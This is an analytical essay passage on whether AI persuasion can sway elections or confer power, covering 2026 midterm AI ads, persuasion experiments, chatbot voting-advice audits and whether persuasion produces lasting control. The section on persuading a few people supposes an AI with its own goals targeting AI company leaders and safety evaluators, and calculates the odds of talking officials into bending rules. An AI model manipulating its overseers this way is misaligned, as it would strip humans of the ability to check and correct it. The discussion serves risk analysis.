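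The 2026 midterms fit the doubters' expectations. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, researchers found close to 300 AI-generated campaign advertisements, mostly from Republicans, backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Democrats won by a landslide, including two Senate candidates whom AI-generated videos had shown mocking the September 11 attacks and defacing a Bible. Foreign operations struggled to find an audience. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from one another, and a Russian operation published more than 150,000 posts on X using over 1,000 automated accounts.

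But nobody knows how the elections would have gone without the advertisements. If AI-generated ads worked as well as ordinary television ads in a Senate race, at about $200 per net vote, $187 million would have gained about 935,000 net votes. More than 100 million people usually vote in a midterm, so that is less than one point of the national margin. A landslide would hide an effect that small. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that the greater danger may be a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure.

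Some of the experiments described earlier also count against the doubters. Mercier's argument depends on people noticing when they should be suspicious, but participants in the AI experiments could barely tell which persuaders made false claims. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not been refuted, mainly because nobody has tested it when the stakes are high. In the trivia quiz that compared Claude with human persuaders, Claude talked people into wrong answers more often than the humans did, even though wrong answers cost participants money. However, the human persuaders had no training and the sums were small.

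People who fear persuasion also object that the average effects in this literature come from past methods. An experiment in which a 2025 model talks to a stranger for ten minutes is weak evidence about a much more capable model, or about one that the person has relied on for three years. Near-zero effects from leaflets are even less relevant, and the average effect of mass advertising is no evidence about whether an AI could persuade five particular officials.

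The doubters can reply that untested abilities could justify almost any fear, and that the audience may be what limits persuasion. Much of AI's lead over the coached debaters came from producing more text, and people can read only so much. Newer models also showed no clear gain over the best combinations of 2025. If attention and existing beliefs set the limit, a more intelligent persuader may not be much more persuasive.

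That reply is convincing for short conversations about politics, where researchers have tested models of very different ability. It is much less convincing for the trusted adviser, because nobody has measured that case and an adviser does not have to overcome the inattention and suspicion that limit other persuaders.

### Persuading a few people

Some routes to power depend on persuading only a few people, such as a general, a judge, an election official or the head of a company. According to *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, the leaders of AI companies would be the obvious first targets. They would not be running such companies if they had not expected AI to turn out well, and like anyone else they are biased towards things they helped to create. Hackenburg and colleagues mention another small group, the people who check AI systems for dangerous behaviour. An AI with its own goals would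 have strong reason to influence their judgement.

How hard this would be depends on how many people a persuader needs. Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of winning over any given official, and that each decides independently. If it needs just one of twenty people with access to a system to bend a rule, its chance of success is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

A persuader with a 2 per cent chance of winning over each person has about a three in a billion chance (0.02⁵) of getting five particular people to agree. It can still be dangerous wherever one person's consent is enough. Even a very good persuader struggles where several people must approve. AI won over 48 per cent of opponents in the policy experiments, and at that rate all five people would agree only about one time in forty.

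Neither percentage is an estimate for real officials. Officials have staff, rivals and professional reasons to be suspicious, and agreeing with a policy statement in a survey is far easier than betraying an employer. They also may not decide independently. If all five consult the same AI system, they could make the same mistake, and requiring several approvals would then offer little protection.

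Ordinary experiments may not be able to settle the question either. A study of 20 generals could detect only an enormous effect, and the generals would know it was a study. The best available evidence may come from fraud and espionage, where skilled people sometimes talk well-protected targets into ruinous decisions. Those cases show that such persuasion is possible, but not how often it fails, because failed attempts rarely become public.

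### Tipping a contest, steering it and keeping control

Arguments about persuasion and power often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that persuasion can change the result of a close contest, that someone can use it to get the result they want, and that it can produce lasting control.

Persuasion can tip a very close election, but that ability gives a persuader no more power than many other people and accidents have. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. If the 620 extra votes that Vector's conversations might have produced at first had all come from Bush voters there, they would have reversed the result, while the 210 left after a month would have cut his lead by only 420. A rainstorm or a confusing ballot paper could also have decided an election that close.

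To steer a contest, a persuader must know in advance that the effort will be enough. Suppose two Senate candidates are tied in the polls and the forecast error in the final margin has a standard deviation of 4 points. A campaign that adds half a point to its margin raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, and one that adds 2 points raises it to 69 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of winning, a campaign must add about 6.6 points.

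Going by Lin and colleagues' American figures, a conversation seems to move the margin by 2.3 to 2.9 points, counting the votes the opponent loses. Even if an AI talked to every voter in the state on the eve of the election, unopposed, it would raise the candidate's chance of winning to only about 74 per cent. The same effort might be enough in a race where voters knew the candidates as little as Canadians knew theirs, since the gain in Canada was at least 7 points. But no campaign could talk to everyone, and an opponent would surely respond.

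A company that runs a popular chatbot comes closest to having that reach, but reach doesn't guarantee control over the result. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how Princeton researchers sent the same questions through the ChatGPT accounts of voters in five states with close Senate races. Before the midterms, when participants named the issue they cared about most and asked for advice, ChatGPT said which candidate suited them better in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, when participants asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those 34 favoured Democrats.

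According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Yale researchers had about 2,500 regular chatbot users converse as they normally would in October 2026. Once people had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The Yale participants could answer follow-up questions, while the Princeton researchers sent fixed questions, which may explain much of the gap between the two studies. A company that wanted to favour one party would have to anticipate millions of such conversations. The Princeton audit also found signs that answers drawing on a user's history leaned slightly towards that user's own party, which moves supporters of different parties in opposite directions.

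Still, the company can change what everybody reads, all at the same time. Before the election, 78 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. A week after the election, none did. That change was probably harmless, but outsiders learned of it only because researchers happened to ask the same questions before and after the election.

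Lasting control is a much larger claim, because the persuader has to keep winning after each message's effect has faded. AI's effect on policy opinions fell by 86 per cent in ten months. A government elected on such a shift would soon face voters who had mostly changed back, unless it kept persuading them or stopped them from voting it out. The Nazis, for example, used radio alongside violence and the banning of rival parties. Kuran's account suggests that such a government may not need people to believe it, as long as each person thinks it is too dangerous to be among the first to object.

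Persuasion could matter more to lasting control if it worked through institutions. A slim majority that lasts one day can elect a government that appoints judges, rewrites electoral law or takes over broadcasters, and those changes fade more slowly than opinions do. Persuasion would then have put the government in office, but whether it kept control would depend on courts, armies and rival parties.

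The other possibility, which Barnes described, is that people consult the same few AI systems every day for years and the persuasion never stops. Fading would then matter much less, because each conversation would renew the effect of the last, as nightly viewing apparently did for Fox News. The ten-month follow-up of AI persuasion measured how much of the effect remained after the persuasion stopped, so it doesn't show what would happen with an AI adviser that people depend on and keep consulting.
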